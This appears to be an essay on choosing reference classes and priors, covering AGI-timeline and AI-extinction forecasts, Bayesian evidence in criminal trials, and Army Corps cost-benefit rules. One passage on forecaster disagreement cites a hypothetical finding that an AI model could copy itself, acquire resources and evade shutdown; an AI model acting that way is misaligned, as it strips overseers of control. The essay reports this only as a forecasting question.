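Linguists can test their dating methods on language families with written histories, but forecasters have no past cases on which to test predictions of an event that has never happened. Nobody has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do almost any mental work as well as people can, and no technology has caused human extinction. Policymakers still want to know when AGI will arrive and whether it could cause a catastrophe, and informed forecasters' estimates of the danger differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

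### One event, many classes

A forecaster usually begins by counting how often the event happened in similar cases. But every case belongs to many groups. The logician John Venn gave an example in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen and benefits nine out of ten people with consumption. John Smith is an Englishman with consumption. His chance of benefiting is 10 per cent based on the record of Englishmen and 90 per cent based on the record of people with consumption.

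Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Smith's doctor could look up only consumptive Englishmen, or she could narrow the group by age, job and diet until Smith is its only member, and probability theory has no rule for where she should stop.

*The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) argues that the reference class problem also affects people who don't define probability as a frequency. Someone who defines it as a degree of belief still needs a reason to hold one degree rather than another. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) similarly argues that calling a patient's probability a degree of belief doesn't settle which facts should constrain it. Hájek's partial remedy is to treat all probabilities as conditional. Smith's chance given that he is English and his chance given that he is consumptive are then different quantities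 that needn't agree. Hájek concedes that Smith must still decide which one to act on.

According to *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem for someone who estimates many individual probabilities at once, as an insurer does, but can't solve it for an individual case. The arrival of AGI is an individual case. Pooling similar cases, as with the coaching programmes, only helps once somebody has decided which cases are similar.

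### Counting the years without it

Even without similar cases, a forecaster can use the fact that the event hasn't happened yet. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how in the 18th century, in what people now call the rule of succession. Treat each year as a trial with the same unknown chance *p* of success, and start from a flat prior on *p*, as in the example of the four towns. The probability of *n* failures in a row is the average of (1 − *p*)ⁿ over all values of *p* between 0 and 1, which is 1/(*n* + 1). Dividing the probability of *n* + *m* failures by the probability of *n* failures gives the chance that the next *m* years also fail, (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). The chance that the event happens within those *m* years is therefore

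*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1)

Researchers usually date the field of AI to a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. By 2026 they had gone 70 years without AGI, so the rule gives a 10/81 chance, or 12 per cent, that it arrives in the next ten. Counting from 2012, when neural networks began to outperform other methods of recognising images, leaves only 14 years of failure and raises the chance to 10/25, or 40 per cent. Counting from Blaise Pascal's calculating machine of 1642 lowers it to 2.5 per cent. The forecast depends on what the forecaster counts as trying to build AGI.

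The flat prior also implies that AGI had a 50 per cent chance of arriving in the first year of trying, which nobody should have believed in 1956. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, replaced this assumption with one based on other fields of research. If the chance of success in the first year is *f*, the simplest version of the formula becomes

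*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1/*f* − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where *f* is 1/2. If *f* is 1/300 and the count of years starts in 1956, the chance of AGI in the ten years from 2026 is 10/379, or 2.6 per cent. Davidson called such priors semi-informative because they are based on general knowledge about research but not on anything specific to AI, such as what current systems can do. He still needed reference classes to choose *f*, such as ambitious technologies that a scientific field has openly set out to build.

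Davidson also varied the unit of trial, using calendar years, years of work by researchers, and computing power. The choice matters because the field has grown. If research effort doubles every ten years, the decade after 2026 will contain slightly more research than the previous seven decades together. Laplace's rule then gives AGI a 50 per cent chance in that decade if the trials are units of research, compared with 12 per cent if they are calendar years.

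Davidson's central estimate was that AGI had about an 8 per cent chance of arriving by 2036, and other plausible assumptions gave 1 to 18 per cent. Davidson's companion summary, *Report on semi-informative priors* (2021), put the chance by 2100 at 20 per cent, with a range of 5 to 35 per cent. These figures predate ChatGPT, but its success would hardly have changed them because of how Davidson built the priors.

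The years without AGI do provide some evidence about which prior was reasonable.

| Prior | Chance it gave to no AGI by 2026 | Chance of AGI in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Flat, counting from 1956 | 1.4% | 12% |
| Flat, counting from 2012 | 6.7% | 40% |
| First-year chance of 1/300, counting from 1956 | 81% | 2.6% |

Someone who started with equal weight on the three priors should now put about 91 per cent on the last one and forecast a 5.6 per cent chance of AGI in the next ten years. Davidson made a similar adjustment, which lowers the weight on priors that made early AGI likely. But the calculation assumes that each year's chance is the same. If AGI needs far more computing power than anyone had in 1970, the failure to build it then is no evidence about the chance of building it in 2030.

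The research institute Epoch AI explained the method in *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*. A reader commented that the idea of a clear-cut "first trial" makes no sense and called the framework "useless". That seems too harsh, because the first-year chance only sets how quickly a forecaster should lose confidence as the years pass, which doesn't require a literal first attempt. The reader is right, though, that nobody can observe the first-year chance.

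### Two groups and the risk of extinction

The rule of succession can also give a prior for human extinction. Our species is about 300,000 years old, so if each year counts as a trial, the chance of extinction by 2100 is 74/300,075, or 0.025 per cent. But we could not have observed a past in which we had died out, and none of those years included machines more capable than people. A forecaster could instead use the record of other large mammals, many of which died out after humans, a more intelligent species, reached their continents.

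In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on risks to humanity with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. It defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Median forecast for AI, by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

The participants had incentives to share their best arguments. But *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side had materially changed the other's views after four months of discussion.

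One argument for trusting the superforecasters is that they have had practice. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) points out that a superforecaster who is generally too optimistic gets corrected when forecasts fail, while an expert on catastrophes may never find out he is too pessimistic. It also finds that people who feared AI more tended to give higher probabilities to dangers that have little to do with AI, so part of the gap between superforecasters and experts may reflect a general outlook.

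However, superforecasters earned their record on short-term questions, and on AI they did worse than the experts in at least one case. During the tournament, superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. Google DeepMind's system reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The experts were closer on the speed of progress, but their extinction forecasts could still be wrong.

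Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly understood the case for worrying. So in 2023 the institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, and had them work together for eight weeks. They read background material, held one-to-one video calls and learned to summarise each other's arguments well. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

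The median forecast that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting a million years, began at 25 per cent among concerned participants and 0.10 per cent among sceptics. By the end, the medians were 20 and 0.12 per cent. The discussion contributed little even to this small convergence, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts cited the response of governments and the public to AI. Another had learned more about how often species died out after humans arrived.

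### Base rates or evidence?

The researchers looked for events by 2030 that would change the participants' minds. The event that would do most to bring the groups together was METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group finding that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The median sceptic gave this a 1 per cent chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 25 per cent. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, about 5 per cent.

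So most of the disagreement doesn't depend on the near-term evidence that the project examined. Rosenberg and colleagues don't calculate how much of this remaining disagreement comes from base rates, and they say they don't know why the two groups prefer different kinds of reasoning. But the participants' explanations suggest that their choice of comparison cases mattered a great deal. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and compared AI with earlier alarms about technology, such as the fear that computers would fail in the year 2000. Concerned participants were more likely to compare it with the arrival of humans among less intelligent animals. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that people would survive alongside machines smarter than themselves.

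The groups also broke the question down differently. Many sceptics listed the things that would all have to go wrong for humanity to die out, and multiplied their probabilities. Concerned participants listed the things that would all have to go right for humanity to survive. Suppose there are five independent steps, each with a 50 per cent chance. The probability of extinction is about 3 per cent if extinction requires all five, and about 97 per cent if survival does. Neither group made an arithmetic mistake, and the whole difference comes from which outcome they treated as the default.

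The two groups also read evidence differently. If METR made the finding, the median sceptic would raise the chance of catastrophe from 0.1 to 1 per cent, which multiplies the odds by about ten. One concerned participant, alias Riley, would go only from 30 to 35 per cent, which multiplies them by about 1.3. Riley already thought the finding more likely than not, so Riley would learn less from it. Each group also said it would learn most from a change of mind among people like its own members. Sceptics would revise their forecasts if superforecasters became worried, but the median sceptic wouldn't move at all if alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what people intend, became less worried.

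The disagreement shrank when the researchers extended the period to a thousand years and included other disasters, such as the loss of half the population. The sceptics then gave a 30 per cent chance of at least one such disaster, and the concerned group gave 40 per cent. The sceptics expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future around 2450, and the concerned group expected it around 2045. Much of the dispute about this century is therefore about the speed of change, and forecasters' views of that speed depend heavily on which past changes they have in mind.

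Values could influence that choice. Someone who most fears missing a real danger has a motive to start from the extinct mammals, and someone more afraid of a false alarm might prefer the year 2000. Rosenberg and colleagues list professional training, personality and social incentives among the possible influences, but they didn't test any. The gap may not matter for some decisions. One participant thought that a 1 per cent chance of 60 per cent of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25 per cent chance.

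### What the forecasts of 2026 compare AI with

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of the institute's standing panel of experts and superforecasters about AGI. The survey used a demanding definition, under which a system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The expert forecasts therefore imply only about a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80 per cent), which the median year alone doesn't show.

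The survey also asked how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies, using a scale devised by Nate Silver. On average, experts gave a 35 per cent chance to an impact on the level of electricity, 24 per cent to one on the level of agriculture and 11 per cent to one on the level of the rise of humans. Superforecasters gave nearly the same answers. The question lets forecasters divide their probability among reference classes, including the comparison that worried the concerned group in 2023.

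The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, extrapolates from AI's own recent progress. It forecasts when AI will reach the "Automated Coder" milestone, the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They gave several reasons, including faster growth in the length of the programming tasks that AI can complete.

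In a later update, the AI Futures Project added forecasts based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI makes programmers at AGI companies twice as fast, that the extra speed doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a twentyfold speed-up. The extra speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19 times their unaided speed, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If programmers were only 1.2 times as fast, the top of the range that a METR study found, reaching a twentyfold speed-up would take about 33 months.

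The three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three methods rely on the same few years of one industry's growth and on parameters that the same people chose. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Their forecasts are also conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, so a government slowdown wouldn't prove the forecasts wrong.

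Still, recent trends have been a good guide over short periods. The institute's panel forecast that by the end of 2026 the best system would succeed 80 per cent of the time on programming tasks that take a skilled person about three and a half hours. Before the survey closed, METR measured just over three hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

Forecasters' reliance on recent trends has also made their forecasts swing. Among the forecasters tracked in *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026), almost all who changed their dates during 2025 moved them later, and all who changed them between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. A consistent Bayesian can't expect to revise a forecast in a particular direction, since anyone who expects next month's news to bring AGI closer should already have moved the date.

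### Does the outside view avoid the problem?

In the 1970s the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky observed that people planning a project tend to reason from its details and neglect how similar projects turned out. Kahneman later called these approaches the inside view and the outside view. He liked to tell the story of a textbook that he and some colleagues expected to write in about two years but that took eight. After they made that estimate, one of them recalled that about 40 per cent of similar teams had never finished and that none of the rest had finished in less than seven years.

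Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified the superforecasters and who co-authored both of the institute's studies of extinction risk, recommends starting with the outside view and then adjusting for the details. This is good advice where similar cases are plentiful. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* cites a 2023 study by Tetlock and colleagues that qualifies this advice. Experts forecasting 25 years ahead were more accurate than simple extrapolation from base rates on some kinds of political question, although much less accurate than they were over two years or less.

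In the textbook example, Kahneman's colleague knew which teams to compare theirs with, and nobody disputed the choice. For AGI, choosing the comparison is the hard part. In a 2021 post, *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo argued that people had stretched the term to cover so many methods that they should stop using it and describe what they were doing. A forecaster who cites "the outside view" for 12 per cent has chosen 1956 as the starting date, and the phrase makes that choice sound like a finding. The criticism applies equally to Kokotajlo's own forecasts, because extrapolating a trend also requires choosing which years to include.

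A forecaster who names a reference class gives critics something to check, while one who reasons from a detailed story may hide dozens of assumptions. People in policy debates rarely even state their starting point. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says it is very hard to find people who state the belief they are starting from.

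Defenders can also use several classes at once. One participant in the 2023 project, under the alias Wesley, thought that conflicting reference classes should at least cast doubt on "extremely confident starting points". Suppose one class implies a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe and another implies 25 per cent. A forecaster who is 90 per cent sure that the first is the right comparison should put the chance at about 2.6 per cent. To reach the median sceptic's estimate of 0.12 per cent, she would have to give the second class a weight of less than one in a thousand. A sceptic can answer that anyone could then raise the average by inventing a frightening comparison, so the weight given to each class has to be justified.

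The result also depends on the method of averaging. With equal weights, averaging the two probabilities gives 12.6 per cent, while averaging their log odds gives 1.8 per cent. A Bayesian predictor such as Scientist AI would average the probabilities, because it treats each class as a hypothesis, but the weights would have to come from its prior.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends asking separately how strong the evidence is for a risk and how strong it is against. Suppose a tenth of the total weight supports a catastrophe, three-tenths supports safety, and the rest supports neither. The forecaster would then tell a policymaker that the probability of catastrophe is between 10 and 70 per cent. That range is too wide to settle most decisions, but it shows how much any single figure would depend on the forecaster's choice of reference class.

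## Prior probability of guilt in court

Unlike forecasters, who can choose their own starting point, jurors must by law presume that the accused is innocent. Since the 1960s, lawyers and statisticians have argued about whether anyone can express that presumption as a number, and whether a court should try.

### One chance in 12 million

In June 1964, someone pushed an elderly shopper to the ground in a Los Angeles alley and took her purse. A neighbour saw a white woman with a blonde ponytail run to a yellow car and a Black man with a beard and moustache drive her away. Police arrested Malcolm and Janet Collins, who roughly fitted this description. The victim couldn't identify Janet, and the neighbour had been unsure about identifying Malcolm at a line-up.

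The Supreme Court of California's *People v. Collins* (1968) describes how the prosecutor tried to strengthen the identification by calling a mathematics instructor, who testified that the probabilities of independent events can be multiplied. The prosecutor supplied the probabilities. He assumed that one car in 10 is partly yellow, one man in 4 has a moustache, one girl in 10 has a ponytail, one girl in 3 is blonde, one man in 10 is Black with a beard, and one car in 1,000 carries an interracial couple. The product is one in 12 million. The jury convicted both defendants, and Malcolm Collins appealed.

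The court ordered a new trial. The prosecutor had no evidence for any of the six figures, and the features weren't independent, since most men with beards also have moustaches. The calculation also ignored the possibility that the witnesses were mistaken or the robbers wore disguises. The prosecutor then treated the combined figure as the chance that the Collinses were innocent, when even a correct figure would have shown only how rare such couples are. Lawyers now call this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy.

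An appendix to the judgment supposes that 12 million couples could have been in the area, each with one chance in 12 million of having all six features. Given that at least one such couple exists, the probability that there is another is about 42 per cent.

The prosecutor's argument left out the prior probability of guilt. If his figures were sound and the robbers certainly had the six features, the match would be 12 million times as probable under guilt as under innocence. If 12 million other couples were each as likely as the Collinses to be the robbers before the match was considered, the odds of guilt after it would be even. With one million other couples, the odds would be 12 to 1, a probability of 92 per cent. The court thought nobody could determine the number of couples.

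### A table for the jury

In 1970 Michael Finkelstein, a lawyer, and William Fairley, a statistician, proposed that an expert should show jurors how a piece of statistical evidence would change a range of priors. In their example, a woman is stabbed to death after a quarrel with her boyfriend, who had hit her before. The knife carries a partial palm print like his, a type found in one person in a thousand. Each juror would use the other evidence to estimate the probability that he used the knife, then look up the new probability in a table.

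| How common the print is | Prior 1% | Prior 25% | Prior 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2% | 40% | 86% |
| 1 in 10 | 9% | 77% | 97% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |

The table would also protect defendants by showing that an impressive figure may prove little if there is hardly any other reason for suspicion. Finkelstein and Fairley expected the strength of the evidence to surprise jurors more often than its weakness. In an informal survey, most people reached a higher probability with Bayes' rule than without it.

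### Tribe's objections

Laurence Tribe, a Harvard law professor with a degree in mathematics, had drafted much of the Collins opinion as a clerk at the California court, though he didn't disclose this until 2004. In *Trial by Mathematics* (1971), he argued that the proposal would make verdicts less accurate and damage the trial in other ways.

He doubted that jurors could produce a meaningful prior. One juror might say 50 per cent because she knows nothing, and another because the evidence has narrowed the suspects to two people, but the table does not distinguish between these two states of mind.

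He also thought that numbers would crowd out evidence that is hard to quantify. Finkelstein and Fairley had assumed that a guilty man would certainly leave a print, and that an innocent man's print could match only by coincidence. But a murderer might wear gloves, and someone else might have planted the boyfriend's knife. If there is a 10 per cent chance that he would leave no print if guilty, and a 10 per cent chance that he was framed if innocent, a prior of 25 per cent gives a 75 per cent probability that he used the knife, not 99.7 per cent.

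The rarity of the print hardly matters in this calculation. Even if only one person in a billion had such a print, the answer would still be 75 per cent, because a frame-up would be far more likely than a coincidence. An expert can measure how rare a print is, but jurors would have to guess the chance of a frame-up. Tribe feared they would neglect it, as Finkelstein and Fairley had.

Tribe's objection based on the presumption of innocence concerns the prior itself. A juror who must name a probability of guilt before hearing the whole case will reasonably notice that police and prosecutors had reasons for choosing the accused. Some of those reasons will come up later as evidence, so the juror would count them twice, and others may be things the law forbids jurors to consider, such as hearsay. Tribe accepted that many jurors already suspect that most defendants are guilty. But he saw the presumption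 as a commitment to treat the accused as innocent until the jury has heard his defence, and he thought a juror who has already put the probability of guilt at 60 per cent can't keep it.

Tribe wouldn't accept a very low prior either. Suppose the evidence is about 1,000 times as probable if the accused is guilty as if he is innocent. A juror who starts at 50 per cent reaches 99.9 per cent, while one who pretends that the accused was picked at random from 200 million Americans reaches only 1 in 200,000, which Tribe regarded as plainly too low. However, the juror who started at 50 per cent must have had some reason to suspect this man more than anyone else. If that reason is proper evidence, the other juror can count it too and her estimate will rise, so a low prior distorts the result only when someone leaves evidence out.

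Tribe's remaining objection was that a jury using the method would end the trial with a number such as 95 per cent, and would convict while acknowledging a 1 in 20 chance that the man was innocent. He distinguished a system that convicts some innocent people despite each jury's best efforts from one in which courts tell juries to accept a stated rate of error. In the second, he thought, the court would be telling the accused that it was willing to sacrifice him for other people's safety. The prosecutor in Collins had similarly told jurors that life would be intolerable unless they risked occasionally convicting an innocent person.

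Tribe's argument about stated doubt has some force as a claim about what a public trial should express. But it gives no reason to think the 95 per cent is wrong, and not stating the number doesn't make the accused any safer. Prosecutors could still use the method in private when deciding whether to bring a charge.

### Replies

Finkelstein and Fairley answered Tribe in the same journal, and the argument continued for decades. Saks and Kidd (1980), in *Human Information Processing and Adjudication*, argued that keeping calculations out of court leaves jurors to rely on biased intuition. A fair comparison has to include the mistakes jurors make without calculations. A juror who hears that one person in a thousand would match the evidence may conclude that a matching defendant is almost certainly guilty, even when there are a million other suspects.

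Tribe's own example also helps his opponents. He used Bayes' rule to show that Finkelstein and Fairley had neglected the chance of a frame-up, and how much this mattered. He acknowledged that mathematics was useful for finding such errors, but objected to its formal use at trial. His objection seems reasonable when jurors have no training, though it is weaker against letting each side's experts examine the other's assumptions before the trial.

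Tribe discussed another case in which a court might accept a probability as correct and still refuse to act on it. A blue bus injures someone, and the only evidence of who owns it is that one company runs four-fifths of the blue buses in town. That statistic is a base rate, like the forecasters' reference classes, and it supports a prior of 80 per cent. In a civil case, the injured person needs to show only that the claim is more likely true than false. But if the statistic were enough on its own, the company would pay for every unexplained accident involving a blue bus, including those it didn't cause, and injured people would have no reason to look for better evidence. Tribe would therefore usually reject the claim unless the injured person could explain why there was no other evidence. His reasons concern fairness and incentives, not the accuracy of the 80 per cent estimate.

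### R v Adams

In the 1990s an English jury heard a defence based on Bayes' rule. A woman raped by a stranger had described a man in his early twenties, but the police arrested Denis Adams, who was 37, after his DNA matched. According to the Open University's *Expert evidence and forensic science in the courtroom*, the victim didn't pick him out of a line-up and thought he looked about 40. His girlfriend gave him an alibi, and the DNA was the only evidence against him. A prosecution expert put the chance that an unrelated innocent man would match at 1 in 200 million.

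The defence wanted jurors to weigh that figure against everything else. Donnelly's *Appealing statistics* describes how he came to explain Bayes' theorem to the judge and jury. The statistician Philip Dawid later set out the calculation, which starts from a prior of 1 in 200,000 because about 200,000 men could have committed the crime, allowing for some from outside the area. The defence suggested that the victim would fail to identify Adams 10 per cent of the time if he were guilty and 90 per cent of the time if he were innocent, which divides the odds of guilt by 9. It put the probability of the alibi evidence at 25 per cent if he were guilty and 50 per cent if he were innocent, which halves the odds.

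| Evidence | Odds of guilt | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1 to 200,000 | 0.0005% |
| Victim does not identify him | 1 to 1.8 million | 0.00006% |
| Alibi | 1 to 3.6 million | 0.00003% |
| Then DNA, if 1 in 200 million would match | 55 to 1 | 98% |
| or DNA, if 1 in 20 million would match | 5.5 to 1 | 85% |
| or DNA, if 1 in 2 million would match | 0.55 to 1 | 36% |

The last two rows matter because the defence disputed the prosecution's figure. All three match probabilities sound like overwhelming evidence of guilt, but with the smallest likelihood ratio, Adams would probably be innocent.

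The less certain figures matter too. If the victim would have failed to identify her real attacker 30 per cent of the time instead of 10, the last row rises to 62 per cent. Laboratory error has a larger effect, and it works like Tribe's frame-up. If a mistake had a one-in-a-million chance of producing a false match, the probability of guilt would fall from 98 to about 22 per cent, even with the prosecution's figure of 1 in 200 million, and a jury that multiplied only the figures it was given would miss this.

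The jury convicted Adams in January 1995, and the Court of Appeal overturned the conviction in April 1996. It found that the trial judge hadn't told jurors how to weigh the DNA evidence if they didn't want to use Bayes' theorem. It also rejected the method itself, and the summary in *Regina v Adams* quotes its view that the theorem plunges jurors into "inappropriate and unnecessary realms of theory and complexity". The judges thought it was the jury's job to weigh one piece of evidence against another, using common sense and knowledge of the world rather than a formula. They also worried that jurors who agreed about the evidence might choose different numbers for it.

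At the retrial the defence used the method again, with a questionnaire that took jurors through the steps. *Probable cause?* in Times Higher Education reports that the second jury also convicted. The Court of Appeal dismissed a second appeal and repeated its criticism of the method in a judgment reported in 1998. The criticism had good practical grounds, since few people can say whether a victim fails to recognise her attacker 10 or 30 per cent of the time. But jurors who don't use the method still have to weigh the victim's failure to recognise her attacker, and nobody can check how they do it.

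### A prior of 0.5 in paternity cases

Paternity-testing laboratories in the United States had long included a prior in their reports. In *State v. Skipper* (1994), a sexual assault case before the Supreme Court of Connecticut, the prosecution relied on a DNA test of a fetus. The expert calculated that the results were 3,496 times as probable if the accused was the father as if a random man was. He reported a 99.97 per cent probability of paternity, which requires a prior of 50 per cent. With a prior of 1 in 1,000, the same test gives a probability of 78 per cent, and with a prior of 1 in 10,000 it gives 26 per cent.

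The court held that a prior of 50 per cent was incompatible with the presumption of innocence, because it assumes before any evidence is heard that the accused may well have committed the crime. The judges added that if the presumption meant a prior of zero, no test could ever show paternity. They concluded that the statistic should not be used in a criminal trial and ordered a new trial. Some other courts disagreed, including a Texas appeals court that accepted 50 per cent as neutral in *Griffith v. State* (1998).

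The Connecticut court was right to reject the 50 per cent prior. As in the famine example, the figure depends on how the possibilities are listed, and here all other men together count as one possibility. But the court's argument about a prior of zero doesn't show that no prior is acceptable, since a prior of zero would make every conviction irrational, with or without statistics. A more sensible reading of the presumption of innocence is that the accused starts out no more likely to be guilty than anyone else who could have committed the crime, as in the defence's calculation for Adams.

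### The expert's number and the jury's

Many forensic scientists responded by having the expert report the likelihood ratio, which depends on scientific knowledge, and leaving the judge or jury to supply the prior and combine the two. A fingerprint expert has no special knowledge of the alibi and shouldn't have to form a view about it.

Three months after the first Adams ruling, the English Court of Appeal set out how experts should present DNA evidence in a case about a different Adams. *Regina v Doheny, Adams* summarises the court's view that the importance of a match depends critically on what else is known about the suspect. The expert should say how rare the profile is and roughly how many people in the country would share it. In the court's example, one person in a million has the profile, so about 26 men in the United Kingdom do, and if nothing else is known about the accused, the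 chance that he is the criminal is about 1 in 26. A Bayesian who gave every man in the country the same prior would get practically the same answer, so the court's example relied on a flat prior even though the court had rejected the theorem.

The Court of Appeal (2010) was more restrictive in *R v T*, a murder case that turned partly on a footwear mark. Slaw's *Probability, Nike Trainers, and Murder* (2011) explains that trainers from the defendant's house matched the pattern at the scene, so it mattered how common they were. The expert had estimated that one shoe in 5 had that pattern, one in 10 was the right size and one in 2 would show similar wear. Together these give a likelihood ratio of 100, but he told the jury only that the evidence gave "moderate" scientific support. The court overturned the conviction. It held that the data on footwear were too uncertain for this calculation,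 and that experts shouldn't use likelihood ratios outside DNA and perhaps other fields with a firm statistical base.

Many forensic scientists objected, with good reason, that "moderate support" is itself a judgement about how much more probable the mark is if the defendant's shoe made it. Forbidding the numbers doesn't remove that judgement, and makes it harder to challenge. But the judges' concern about the data was reasonable, because the 1 in 5 figure came from shoes in a forensic laboratory's database, and national sales figures would have given a much lower frequency for the pattern.

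Later guidance kept the likelihood ratio. In 2015 the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes recommended that experts compare how probable their findings are under the prosecution's account and under the defence's. Experts may express the ratio in numbers or words, but should leave the probability of guilt to the court. England's Forensic Science Regulator issued similar guidance in 2021.

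The division is imperfect because the likelihood ratio depends on the alternative to the defendant's guilt. If the culprit is a stranger, the chance that the defendant's DNA matches might be one in a billion, but it is much higher if the culprit is the defendant's brother. Someone has to decide how likely it is that the brother did it, and an expert who reports only the figure for strangers in effect assigns a prior of zero to the brother's guilt.

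### Could a court set the prior?

If a court lets each juror choose a prior, the jurors may use twelve different ones without disclosing them. In *The opportunity prior* (2019), Norman Fenton, David Lagnado, Christian Dahlman and Martin Neil proposed a rule for calculating the prior. They start with a crime on an island with *n* people, each of whom has a prior of 1/*n*. For an ordinary crime, they find the smallest area and period around the crime that certainly include the accused, and estimate how many people were there. If cameras show him in a shopping centre with 999 other people at the time of a murder, his prior is 1 in 1,000. If the best evidence only puts him somewhere in a town of 200,000, it is 1 in 200,000.

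The rule works only where a crime certainly occurred and one person committed it, so it doesn't help when the dispute is whether a death was an accident. It also treats a toddler and an armed man in the shopping centre as equally likely killers until other evidence separates them. The count is often a rough estimate, but both sides can argue about it in open court, and the police's decision to charge someone has no effect on it. The rule therefore seems to express the presumption of innocence better than a prior of 50 per cent or zero.

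Courts have not generally adopted a standard prior probability of guilt. In England and Wales, experts give match probabilities for DNA and often use a verbal scale for other evidence, and judges give jurors no formula for combining these with the rest of the case. A likelihood ratio of 100 raises the probability of guilt to about 1 in 2,000 for a juror who began at 1 in 200,000, and to about 99 per cent for one who began at even odds. Both jurors hear the same testimony, just as two users would see the same figure from an AI system that reported only likelihood ratios.

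## Cost-benefit rules at the US Army Corps of Engineers

Officials who build dams with public money have to explain their decisions. Theodore Porter's history *Trust in Numbers* (1995) describes how the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds civilian levees, dams and harbours as well as serving the army, came to do so by following written rules for calculating costs and benefits. The rules included a fixed discount rate, which could determine whether a dam was judged worth building before anyone had studied the river.

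Porter's chapter *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis* explains that early in the 20th century people usually accepted the Corps's figures on its authority. In the Flood Control Act of 1936, Congress declared that the federal government should take part in flood control if "the benefits to whomsoever they may accrue are in excess of the estimated costs". Porter (1996), in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, writes that until 1936 the congressional committees overseeing the Corps seldom looked hard at its calculations, because their members wanted projects for their own districts. The National Academies' *Analytical Methods and Approaches for Water Resources Project Planning* (2004) quotes his remark that the Act was an attempt by Congress "to control its own bad habits".

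### Attacks on the Corps's figures

The 1936 Act also brought far more money, which attracted stronger opponents. Electricity companies regarded power from public dams as creeping socialism. They argued that the Corps overstated the benefits by ignoring how demand for power varies during the day. Railways objected to canals that would take their freight. They sent representatives to congressional hearings to ask how the Corps had sampled shippers, forecast traffic and chosen its interest rate.

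The benefit of a waterway is roughly the tonnage it carries multiplied by the saving on each ton, so a railway opposing a project could dispute either number. For example, if the Corps expected 2 million tons a year and a saving of 50 cents a ton, it would estimate a benefit of 1 million dollars a year. A railway's expert who expected 1.5 million tons and 40 cents would estimate 600,000 dollars. Porter reports that the opponents won few of these disputes, but that their questions made it very hard for the Corps to defend its figures as a matter of professional discretion.

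### The Kings River

The Corps's most damaging dispute was with another federal agency, the Bureau of Reclamation. The Corps was responsible for flood control, and the Bureau irrigated dry land in the western states. Both wanted to build a dam at Pine Flat on the Kings River, which flows from the Sierra Nevada into the farmland of central California. The dam would hold back floods and release the water when farmers needed it. People had long recognised its value, according to the court in *United States v. Tulare Lake Canal Company*, a later lawsuit.

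The choice of agency affected who would pay. The Bureau's rules required local people to pay a share of the costs and limited how much land one owner could irrigate with the water. In an oral history published by the Army Corps of Engineers, one speaker recalled that local water users wanted the Corps to build the dam so they wouldn't have to pay for the water.

A presidential directive made the choice of agency depend on the balance between irrigation and flood-control benefits, but each agency measured these benefits in its own way, and their results contradicted each other. This can happen even when analysts agree about the river. Suppose, as an invented example, that flood protection alone would add $200,000 a year to the valley's crops, irrigation alone $300,000, and both together $1 million, because the most valuable crops need both. An analyst who counts flood control first credits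 it with $200,000 and irrigation with the other $800,000. One who counts irrigation first credits it with $300,000 and flood control with $700,000. Each agency could therefore make its own purpose appear more valuable, and win the dam, by counting that purpose last.

Congress backed the Corps and President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the two sides fought openly for more than a decade. Congress authorised the Corps to build the dam in 1944, and the Corps finished it in 1954. The large landowners gained less than they had hoped because, according to Environmental Law Reporter's summary of the appeal ruling, *United States v. Tulare Lake Canal Co* (1976), the Bureau's land limits still applied. To receive the water, owners had to sell their excess land at pre-project prices.

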